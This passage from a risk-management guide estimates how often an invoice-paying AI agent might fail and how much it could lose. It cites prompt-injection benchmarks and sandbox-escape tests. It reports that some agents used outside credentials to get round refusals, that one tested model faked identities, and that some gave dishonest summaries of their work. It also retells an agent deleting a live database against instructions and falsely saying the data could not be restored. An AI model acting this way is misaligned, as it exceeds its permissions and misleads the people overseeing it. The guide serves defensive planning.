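The most useful figures for entries 15 and 19 come from a prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen, and uses 1,130 attack patterns. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for attackers who had up to 15 attempts. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for 40 attackers a year.

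| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | At least one of 40 attackers succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 91% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Over 99% |

With only one attempt each, the rates are 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, which give yearly chances of 8% and 18%. The attackers' persistence therefore matters at least as much as the choice between these two models. The figures probably overstate the danger from ordinary invoice fraud, because few fraudsters have 1,130 proven attacks to choose from. The ranking also deserves some caution, because Anthropic's models do best on a benchmark that Anthropic helped to build.

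Scores from different system cards may not be comparable. TechFeed reports that the new benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. The 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and the 0.2% for Opus 5 therefore don't show that the risk fell more than 20-fold.

Other tests cover agents that browse the web. In 129 test environments, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, VentureBeat reports. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. If each hostile invoice were like one of those scenarios, then at that rate there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of 40 hostile invoices a year would succeed. The result is encouraging for Opus 5,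 but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the invoice agent is safe.

For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, in tests where attackers adapted their methods and had 200 attempts per scenario. The invoice agent doesn't write code, so these rates are weaker evidence for entry 15 than the mixed benchmark.

An entry's likelihood can change greatly depending on which of OpenAI's figures is used. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 99.99% robustness against direct injection, in which the attacker addresses the model itself, and 97.13% against indirect injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content the model reads. If the agent ran on GPT-6 Sol, the first score would put the yearly chance for entry 15 at 0.4%, and the second would put it at 69%. Entry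 15 describes indirect injection, so 69% is the better starting point.

### Published rates for unauthorised actions

In entry 22, the agent uses a manager's password to get round a refusal. The closest test is one Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment) and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security lists how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

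| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The two lowest rates are too close to rank those models. More importantly, every rate applies to cases where an agent has reached a dead end and has a way round it, so the company has to estimate how often such cases occur. Suppose the lookup tool refuses the agent 100 times a year, and the agent could get a working password on five of those occasions. The chance of entry 22 happening in a year would then be about 15% at the rate for Opus 5.5 and 92% at the rate for Mythos 5.

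Opus 5, which runs the invoice agent, isn't in the table. Using the figure for Opus 5.5 would assume that the two models behave alike, but related models can behave very differently: the figure fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Until the company has tested its own agent, a range of 15% to 92% reflects the uncertainty better than either number. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

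Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" in cybersecurity work, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But OpenAI's system card also includes findings from outside testers, who saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and create fake identities. The 0% comes from one test, and a company that copied it into entry 22 would be ignoring contrary evidence in the same document.

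Many claims about unauthorised actions only compare one model with another. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions. A company can use such a claim only if it has measured the older model on its own work. If it counted six unauthorised payments in a year with Sol, three would be a reasonable first guess for a year with Astra, and it should then check that guess by counting Astra's unauthorised payments.

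The evidence for entry 16, in which the agent marks unmatched invoices as matched, is only indirect. Digital Applied, citing Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that 4.6% of the new model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 4.6% rate should not be applied to all 50,000 invoices, because coding tasks and routine payments have little in common, but the figures show that the choice of model can make a large difference to honest reporting. For an agent built on newer models, the place to start assessing entry 16 is the "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

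### Where a rate stops applying

An attack's success rate can change greatly when the agent uses a different kind of tool. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by then.

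Smaller differences, such as how an agent reaches its tools, also affect which score applies. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's robustness as 1.000 for connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as email, and 0.910 for function calls, through which a model uses tools that a developer has defined. If the invoice agent reads its mailbox through a connector but changes bank details through a function call, the score of 1.000 covers only reading the mailbox.

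Instructions also change the results. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message) includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. This matters for entry 20, where an employee asks the agent to redirect a payee's money. If the company's own system prompt covers only invoice formats, results from claude.ai will probably make the agent look safer than it is.

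Some tests don't allow for attackers adapting. For its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested prompt injection on connectors using attacks it already knew, according to VentureBeat. Such a test shows whether known attacks still work. A criminal who wants $400,000 has good reason to write a new attack, so the result should set only the lower end of the likelihood range.

The product that the company uses may lack some of the supplier's safeguards. A supplier can run filters in its own apps that a product vendor or a cloud service doesn't include. For the browser agent on Opus 4.8, going without the safeguards would raise the chance of success per attempt from 0.5% to 31.5%. With 40 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success would rise from 18% to near certainty. The company should ask whoever sells it access to the model to state in writing which safeguards run on its account. Until it has an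 answer, it should use the rate without safeguards.

No standard factor adjusts for all these differences. A company can start with the range between the lowest and highest published rates that plausibly apply, widen it by an amount it can defend, and label that amount as judgement. Testing a copy of its own agent will usually narrow the range more than consulting another system card would.

### When there is no published rate

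No supplier has tested the company's payment tool, so entry 18, the duplicate payment, has no published rate. The company can run the test itself. Suppose it makes a copy of the tool fail to confirm a payment 1,000 times, and the agent pays twice in 20 of those cases (2%). If the real tool fails to confirm one payment in 1,000, or 50 a year, the chance of at least one duplicate in a year is about 64%.

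For entry 20, the company may know how often employees attempt fraud but not how often the agent would help. If its records show one attempt in ten years, it can assume that the agent would always help and enter 10% a year as an upper limit. If tests show that the agent often refuses, the company can lower that figure.

Sometimes there is neither a test nor a history, as with entry 21, in which the agent blocks a payee it wrongly suspects. The risk owner can then enter a wide range, such as 1% to 30%, with the word "judgement", the names of the people who chose the range and an early review date. Entering "not estimated" is also acceptable, but entering zero isn't, because people will read it as a finding.

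The supplier's overall rating can't serve as the likelihood in the register, because it concerns catastrophes. Many registers use a five-point scale that defines "low" as, for example, less than a 10% chance a year. If the supplier's "low" were copied into the register, readers would take it for that kind of estimate.

The rating also doesn't track the rates that matter to a customer. Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low" in August, when its assessment covered Mythos 5, and "low" again in November for Mythos 5.2. Between those two models, the share of sandbox scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files fell by a factor of more than 12. A company that copied the rating into its register would have recorded no change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with the November rating but describes such assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes".

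### A completed evidence record

For entry 15, the company starts with the published rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. It expects some criminals to send a second or third version of an invoice but very few to send 15, so it chooses a rate of 0.5% per invoice. With 40 hostile invoices a year, the likelihood is 18% a year. To allow for its own untested tools and instructions, the company halves the lower published rate to 0.1% and doubles the higher one to 4%, which gives a yearly likelihood between 4% and 80%.

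That range is too wide to help much with a decision, so the record also lists the test that would narrow it. If the company sent 1,000 varied hostile invoices to a copy of its agent and none succeeded, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.3% per invoice, or 11% a year. That limit would apply only to attackers no better than the company's testers.

| Field | Evidence record for entry 15 |
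|---|---|
| Event | Hidden text in an emailed invoice makes the agent replace a payee's bank details; the company pays a criminal |
| Model and configuration | Claude Opus 5 through the API; four tools; may change bank details; no payment cap |
| Supplier's claim | Prompt injection succeeds in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts |
| Test conditions | 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control; 1,130 attack patterns |
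| Date of claim | July 2026 |
| Exposure | 40 hostile invoices a year (company's estimate) |
| Rate used | 0.5% per invoice (judgement, between the two published rates) |
| Company's checks | None that would catch a changed account number |
| Likelihood | 18% a year |
| Range | 4% to 80% a year |
| Differences from the test | Company's own tools, instructions and invoices; attackers who adapt; safeguards on the API not yet confirmed |
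| Source | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 |
| Grade | Level 5: supplier's own result, though outside bodies helped to build the benchmark |
| Next step | Send 1,000 varied hostile invoices to a copy of the agent |
| Recorded | 24 November 2026, by the risk manager |

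## Calculating and limiting the damage an agent's access allows

The yearly likelihood for entry 15 ranges from 4% to 80%, because nobody can predict well how the agent will treat a hostile invoice. The possible loss is easier to calculate, since it depends more on the agent's access than on its behaviour. An agent can't pay out more than its account can draw on, whatever made it pay. The damage bound, which practitioners often call the "blast radius", is the largest loss an agent's access allows before someone or something stops it.

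For a single asset, such as a bank balance, the bound is the smaller of two amounts:

min(*V*, *r* × *t*)

*V* is the value of what is there, *r* is the most the agent can move or destroy in a day, and *t* is the number of days until it stops. The bound for the whole agent adds up its assets and then adds *D*, the cost of harm that nobody can undo, such as the disclosure of confidential messages:

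damage bound = sum of min(*V*, *r* × *t*) for every asset + *D*

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, defines similar concepts but gives no formula. It calls everything an agent can access, do or contact its "reachable surface". The harm still possible once controls are in place is its "effective blast radius", which is roughly the damage bound without a dollar figure. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst outcome the agent can produce before somebody else has to make a decision.

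The time *t* runs from the first harmful action to the last, so it includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and cutting the agent off. Companies are often slow to notice. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* summarises a survey of IT leaders and employees by Delinea, which sells identity-security software. Fewer than one in five organisations detected their latest case of an agent exceeding its intended access while it was happening, and many took a day or longer. Delinea benefits from such findings, and the summary gives no sample size, so the exact share deserves little weight. Still, a company that has never measured its response time shouldn't assume that *t* is a few minutes.

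Cutting an agent off requires both ending its task and cancelling its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending the task may leave a credential working elsewhere, and that cancelling the credential may not stop work already under way. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC similarly wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" at once, which may mean blocking the agent's network access and its connection to the model, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

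### What to count

The calculation starts with everything the agent has permission to do, including things it has never done. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that finds an instruction in a ticket to include a different customer's details in its reply. The agent complies, because its credential can read the entire customer table. A log of its past work might have shown only one customer record per ticket. Similarly, the invoice agent may never have paid out more than $95,000 in a day, but the bound is based on the $3 million it could pay.

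Credentials can extend an agent's access well beyond its own tools. The NCSC counts the keys that programs use to call other services, permissions that one service has granted to another, and logins that are still open. For the invoice agent, the company should also count any passwords in the mailbox. If the manager's password in entry 22 opens a store of contracts, the company should include those contracts in the calculation. It should also include other agents that act on this agent's requests. If the invoice agent could ask a purchasing agent to order goods, the purchasing agent's spending limit would be part of the bound on the damage the invoice agent could do.

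The company next works out which harms it can reverse. It can restore a deleted record from a backup, so the loss is the cost of restoring it plus any work done since the last backup. It may recover a payment if the bank acts quickly or the recipient is honest, but the bound should include the full amount. The company cannot undo the disclosure of confidential text, even if the recipient promises to delete it.

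Finally, only controls that work outside the model count as limits on the damage. An instruction never to pay more than $5,000 may make a larger payment less likely, but the agent can still make one. A written policy has the same weakness. In Delinea's survey, 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on what data AI tools could access, but only 57% said it was documented and enforced well enough for them to understand what those tools were permitted to access.

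Telling an agent not to do something doesn't remove its ability to do it, as a case from July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a software-development company. He had told the agent to make no changes, but according to his public posts it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. No attacker was involved, and the agent had permission to delete the database. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. An agent confined to a test database can't delete the live one, even if it ignores its instructions.

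Filters that look for hostile instructions don't reduce the bound either. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". A risk register can give such a filter more credit by recording a lower likelihood. A filter that caught 95% of hostile invoices would reduce the likelihood for entry 15 from 18% a year to about 1%, provided that criminals didn't learn to write text the filter misses. A hostile invoice that got through could still cost $3 million.

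### The bound on payments

Without a cap, the $3 million balance could be gone within minutes, so reacting quickly would make little difference and the bound on payments is the whole balance. If the bank tops up the account from a reserve or allows an overdraft, *V* has to include that money too.

Suppose the company makes three changes. The bank refuses to release more than $100,000 a day, the agent loses its power to change bank details, and an employee reconciles every payment within two days by comparing the bank statement with purchase orders and delivery records. The bound is now

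min($3,000,000, $100,000 × 2) = $200,000

The company needs all three changes to get this result. Without the cap, the agent could still empty the account before anyone looked. Without the reconciliation, bad payments might go unnoticed for months, and at $100,000 a day they would empty the account in 30 days.

An agent that can change bank details can defeat the reconciliation. If it has put a criminal's account number in a genuine payee's record, each payment will still match a real order for goods that arrived. The first person to notice may be the payee, who complains after a month without money. By then the agent could have sent the full $3 million by paying out $100,000 a day for 30 days, without ever exceeding the daily cap.

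The bound also depends on how the cap defines a day. If the cap resets at midnight, a 48-hour period can include parts of three calendar days, which raises the bound to $300,000. A cap on every rolling 24-hour period avoids this. Weekends can also raise the bound. If the agent pays on Saturdays and Sundays but the employee has until Tuesday to check Friday's payments, four days of payments could go out, and the bound is $400,000. Paying only on working days would bring it back to $200,000. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run agents during office hours at first, when more people are available to supervise.

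Most failures would cost much less than the bound. Once the agent can pay only the accounts already on record, an overpayment goes to a firm the company knows, which will often return it or deduct it from the next bill. But the bound doesn't cover losses from missed payments, such as entry 21, where an unpaid payee stops deliveries. The company would have to estimate that loss from the cost of each day without the goods.

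### Why the mailbox needs its own bound

None of these changes protects the 40,000 messages in the accounts mailbox. An agent can read thousands of messages a day, so it could disclose nearly all of them, and reconciling payments two days later won't undo the disclosure. The company may know of only one way for messages to leave, the payment reference line in entry 19, but it should count the entire mailbox as at risk until someone has checked for others.

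The company knows the maximum number of messages that could be disclosed, but it can only estimate what disclosure would cost. If legal review and notifying the people affected cost an average of $10 per message, disclosing all 40,000 messages would cost $400,000. If the company capped payments and did nothing else, it could then lose twice as much through the mailbox as through the bank account. The average can also mislead, since one message about a planned takeover might do more harm than thousands of ordinary invoices.

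The cheapest improvement is to give the agent a separate mailbox that receives only invoices and deletes its copies after a month. At 200 invoices a day over 21 working days, the mailbox would hold about 4,200 messages. At the same cost per message, the damage would be at most $42,000. An invoice-only mailbox is also less likely to contain a manager's password.

The table adds the payee records. The company assumes 1,500 payees and, at first, no usable backup, so employees would have to phone every payee to rebuild the records, spending half an hour on each at a labor cost of $40 an hour. The company doesn't count the purchase orders separately, because copies of nearly all of them are in the original mailbox.

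| Asset | Original access | After the changes | Can the company undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $3,000,000: the whole balance | $200,000: two days at the cap | Sometimes |
| Payee records | $30,000: phone 1,500 payees | $500: restore last night's backup | Yes |
| Mailbox | $400,000: 40,000 messages | $42,000: 4,200 messages | No |
| Total | $3,430,000 | $242,500 | |

### What each limit does and how it fails

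Most of the other limits depend on the agent having a separate identity, meaning its own account in each system. This lets the company give the agent fewer permissions than any employee has and shut it down without locking anyone else out, though it doesn't reduce the loss by itself. If the agent used the head of accounts' login instead, it would have every permission she had collected over the years. Some IT leaders told Delinea that they rely on this arrangement to limit an agent's access. Separate identities also help with investigations. Only 36% of the IT respondents could always trace an agent's access to sensitive data to the person who had authorised it. A separate identity stops limiting the agent's access when someone lends the agent a second login to get past an obstacle and forgets to take it back.

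Read-only access prevents an agent from changing or deleting records, but not from disclosing them. The restriction can also end without anyone at the company deciding to lift it. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. The company should therefore block any new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

Expiry limits how long a forgotten or stolen credential can be used. In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when its session ended, so the access could last until an audit or until an employee remembered it. Expiry is less useful against an agent that is still working. The invoice agent needs a valid credential all day, and it could pay out the full $100,000 using one that lasts only an hour. The NCSC suggests giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime and, where possible, using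 an intermediary program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never receives it.

Spending caps work best when the bank or payment system enforces them, because they then apply however the agent came to request the payment. They can still fail to catch commitments to future payments. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent tries to renew an expiring subscription to document-signing software so that it can keep processing invoices. The payee and amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. If the contract ran for three years at $1,000 a month, the first payment would use 1% of a $100,000 daily cap, but the company would owe $36,000 in total. Caps on individual agents can also understate the possible loss when several agents draw on one account. Five agents capped at $100,000 each could together pay out $500,000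 a day.

A daily cap on records limits the total size of a leak only if somebody is watching for one. The invoice agent might manage with 300 messages a day, which would limit a two-day leak to 600. But the reconciliation checks only payments, so it wouldn't detect the agent reading messages it shouldn't. If nobody reviews the mailbox log, *t* has no limit, and the agent could still go through all 4,200 messages in 14 days.

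Restricting network access limits where an agent can send data. The NCSC recommends blocking all connections by default and permitting only those on a list. Its four-level scale runs from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running on the organisation's own machines. A setup mistake can defeat the restriction, as the 2026 test incidents showed, so the NCSC advises several layers of isolation and regular checks. An agent can also send data it shouldn't over a permitted connection. The invoice agent has to reach the bank, so blocking other sites doesn't prevent the disclosure in entry 19. If the payment system filled in the reference line from the invoice number, the agent would have nowhere to put the text.

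The NCSC divides human oversight into three arrangements. People may approve each action before it happens ("human in the loop"), watch and step in when necessary ("human on the loop"), or leave the agent to work without review ("human out of the loop"). Only prior approval can stop the first bad payment. Watching reduces *t*, which limits the damage from a slow leak but not from a payment that takes a second.

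If an agent destroys data, backups limit the damage to the cost of restoring it and the work lost since the last good copy. They fail if the agent's account can also delete the backups, or if the damage began before the oldest copy was made. If an agent introduced small errors into payee records for six weeks and the company kept backups for only 30 days, there would be no clean copy to restore. Someone should also practise restoring from the backups. Lemkin got his data back, but the agent had wrongly told him he couldn't, and for a while he had no other information.

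### Dangerous combinations of access

Some permissions are far more dangerous together than apart. Willison gives a three-part test for the theft of data, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- the agent has access to private data;
- it is exposed to content that an attacker could control;
- it can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data away.

An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data left by, which suggests that the outward connection is often the easiest of the three to remove. Willison adds that vendors can't block that route for customers who combine tools themselves,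 because only the customers are responsible for the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a design rule and widens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes something or communicates externally.

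An agent that needs all three should not work on its own. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The important difference is that the third property in Willison's test covers only outward communication, while Meta's also covers changes, such as editing a record or making a payment. If the payment system fills in the reference line and the invoice agent has no other way to send text outside, the agent passes Willison's test, because a criminal can't use it to steal messages. It still has all three of Meta's properties, because it reads email from strangers, works with a sensitive bank account and releases payments. Meta's rule fits entry 15 better because that entry is about stolen money rather than stolen data.

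The company could remove any one of the three. To remove [A], it could accept invoices only through a website where known payees log in, although a payee whose systems had been hacked could still send a malicious file. To remove [C], it could have the agent prepare payments for an employee to release.

Removing [B] would mean splitting the work between an agent and ordinary software. The agent would read the invoice without access to the mailbox, the records or the bank, and would output only an order number, an invoice number and an amount. The software would check these against the purchase order and pay the account on record. Hidden text could still make the agent report a wrong amount, but the software would reject any amount that didn't match the order. Meta permits a similar change partway through a session, as long as an attack that enters through untrusted input can't use sensitive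 access to take an outward action.

A company needs both the Rule of Two, which makes prompt injection less dangerous, and the damage bound, which shows what any failure could cost. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. The invoice agent has a bound of $200,000 but breaks the rule because it has all three properties. One of Meta's examples, a coding agent with [B] and [C], satisfies the rule because it works on live systems but reads only material from trusted authors. It could still delete a database by mistake, as Lemkin's agent did without any attacker involved. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

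### The cost in usefulness

Limiting an agent's access also limits the work it can do, and people who find the limits annoying may go around them. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees admitted that they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools. OpenAI sells agents, so it has reason to worry about limits that discourage their use, but the survey suggests the worry is justified.

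Some permissions are more useful to the company than others, so limiting them is more of a loss. If the invoice agent's payees change their bank details 300 times a year, and an employee spends 15 minutes phoning each one and entering the new number, the work takes 75 hours a year and costs $3,000 at $40 an hour. In return, the reconciliation works again and the bound on payments stays at $200,000 rather than $3 million. The cap is more of a nuisance, because the agent normally pays $80,000 a day and reaches the cap when payments are 25% higher than usual. Any further payments wait until the next day or until an employee releases them. A company whose bills mostly fall due at the end of the month would need a higher cap on those days and should calculate the bound from that higher figure.

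An agent's past use of its permissions is a poor guide to the most damage it could do, but it does help the company decide which permissions to remove. Removing one that the agent hasn't used in three months probably won't interrupt any work. OpenAI recommends starting with the access a clearly defined task requires and adding more as evidence accumulates that the limits hold. Starting with broad access and removing it later is harder because people will have built their work around it.

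The company could also give the agent less of the work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national agencies wrote together, advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. The agencies would prefer agents to do only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. Paying invoices from a $3 million account is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. If 85% of the invoices matched their orders exactly, ordinary software could pay those and the agent would handle only the other 30 a day. These would total $12,000 on an average day, so a daily cap of $15,000 would be enough and the two-day bound would fall to $30,000. The agent would still handle the invoices that ordinary software handles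 badly, but its error rate would probably rise because it would see only difficult ones.

Some agents cannot do their work if their access is limited enough to prevent serious damage. A coding agent that repairs live systems needs the power to change them, and a cap on payments does not limit the damage those changes could do. The company then has to decide, based on its risk appetite, whether the agent's work is worth the most damage its access allows.

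### Approvals that nobody reads

Human approval is the usual safeguard when an agent needs dangerous access, but people often approve requests without checking them. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way its own rule can fail. Problems are also harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review, according to the NCSC's earlier advice from May 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

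The invoice agent makes 200 payments a day. At two minutes each, approving them all would take six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of a clerk's day and would use up most of the savings the company hoped for. A clerk who has approved thousands of correct payments will also expect the next one to be correct. If only payments above $5,000 and first payments to a payee needed approval, there might be four a day, and the clerk could spend five minutes on each. This would focus the clerk's attention on the payments where a single mistake costs most, but it would not lower the $200,000 bound, because the agent could still make 40 payments of $5,000 without approval.

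OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, what it changes and where it goes, rather than only the name of a familiar service. For a payment, the details shown to the clerk should come from the bank and the purchase order, because an agent that has made a mistake may repeat it in its own summary. Asking the clerk to type in the amount from the order is better still, because she has to open the order to do it.

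A company can measure how well approval works by adding false payment requests to the queue. If clerks approved eight of 20 over three months, they would be stopping about 60% of bad payments. That would justify a lower likelihood in the register, but the damage bound should stay at $200,000 because some bad payments would still get through.

Some suppliers are reducing the number of actions a person has to approve. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, in which its coding agent Claude Code asks for permission less often, the default on several paid plans. OpenAI describes "guardian agents" that quickly evaluate and authorise other agents' access. A clerk's attention may lapse after 200 invoices, so a second model may well catch more problems. But text that misled the first model may also mislead the second, especially if both come from the same supplier. The second model's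 approval should therefore lower the estimated likelihood of damage, but not the estimate of the most damage the agent's access allows.

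## Scoring the entries and adding them up

Entry 15 now has a likelihood of 18% a year. Its damage bound is $3 million with the agent's original access, or $200,000 after the company's three changes to how the agent makes payments. Leadership also needs to know how the entry compares with the rest of the register, and what all the entries could cost together.

Many companies score the entries with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor scores each event from 1 to 5 on both scales and multiplies the scores, so the results run from 1 to 25. The bands below are invented but fairly typical.

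| Score | Likelihood in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 30% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 4 | 30% to 70% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 5 | Over 70% | Over $1 million |

With the original access, entry 15 scores 3 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and multiplying them gives 15. Suppose the register also has an entry for a burst pipe in the warehouse, with a 35% chance a year and a loss of $120,000. It scores 4 on both scales, which gives 16, so the company would deal with the pipe first. But the pipe would cost an average of $42,000 a year, and entry 15 could cost more than ten times as much.

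### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such errors follow from the mathematics of matrices. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, so the ten-pound leak gets the higher risk rating because each spill is larger, even though the one-ounce leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

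The errors are worst when frequent events are mild and rare events are severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate Cox's proof with a two-by-two matrix and a simple relationship:

frequency = *z* − severity

Suppose *z*, the sum of an event's frequency and severity, is 0.75, and any score above 0.5 counts as "high". An event with a severity of 0.1 then has a frequency of 0.65. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is low and its frequency is high, but its actual risk, frequency times severity, is only 0.065. An event with a severity and frequency of 0.375 each is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium event here carries less risk than every low one, so a company would do better choosing between them at random than using the matrix.

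The invoice agent's entries probably follow this pattern, since duplicate payments are common and cheap, while an emptied account is rare and ruinous. It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones. It failed only after they added invented infections that fitted the same pattern. Even with the real data, the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

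A matrix also hides uncertainty. The likelihood range for entry 15, from 4% to 80% a year, covers scores from 2 to 5, but the assessor has to pick one. Entry 20, the dishonest employee, has an estimated likelihood of 10%, which is on the boundary between two scores, so a tiny revision could move its total from 10 to 15. The scores also barely reflect the best improvement the company can make. The three changes cut the damage bound for payments by a factor of 15, but the score for entry 15 only falls from 15 to 12.

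The biggest problem for a company that wants a total is that matrix scores can't meaningfully be added. Nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one, according to an international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues. The scores are ranks, like places in a race, and Krisper points out that adding or multiplying ranks has no defined meaning.

### Simulating a year many times

The alternative is to estimate how often each event happens and how much it costs, in ordinary units. The best-known method is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. According to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*, the Swiss telecoms company's security team turned to FAIR after finding its five-by-five chart biased and ambiguous, since nobody could say, for example,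 what "red" meant.

The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes FAIR as a standard. An analyst first describes one loss and who bears it. The analyst then estimates the loss's frequency, either directly from past records or by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the share that succeed. In entry 15, a 0.5% success rate on 40 hostile invoices a year gives 0.2 successes a year. The magnitude includes the direct loss and any further losses caused by other people's reactions, such as a lawsuit from an unpaid payee.

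Each estimate is a range that the analyst should be 90% sure contains the true value. To test a range, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

A computer then combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values over and over:

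1. For each entry, record a range for the yearly frequency and a range for the loss, with the most likely value of each.
2. Draw a frequency at random from each range.
3. Use that frequency to draw the number of events in one simulated year, usually from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a fixed time.
4. Draw a loss for each event, and reduce any loss above the damage bound to the bound.
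5. Add up the losses from all the entries.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 10,000 times.
7. For each amount of money, count the share of simulated years in which the total was higher.

Plotting the results of step 7 gives a loss exceedance curve. If losses exceeded $1 million in one simulated year in ten, for example, the curve passes through 10% at $1 million.

### What the invoice agent could lose

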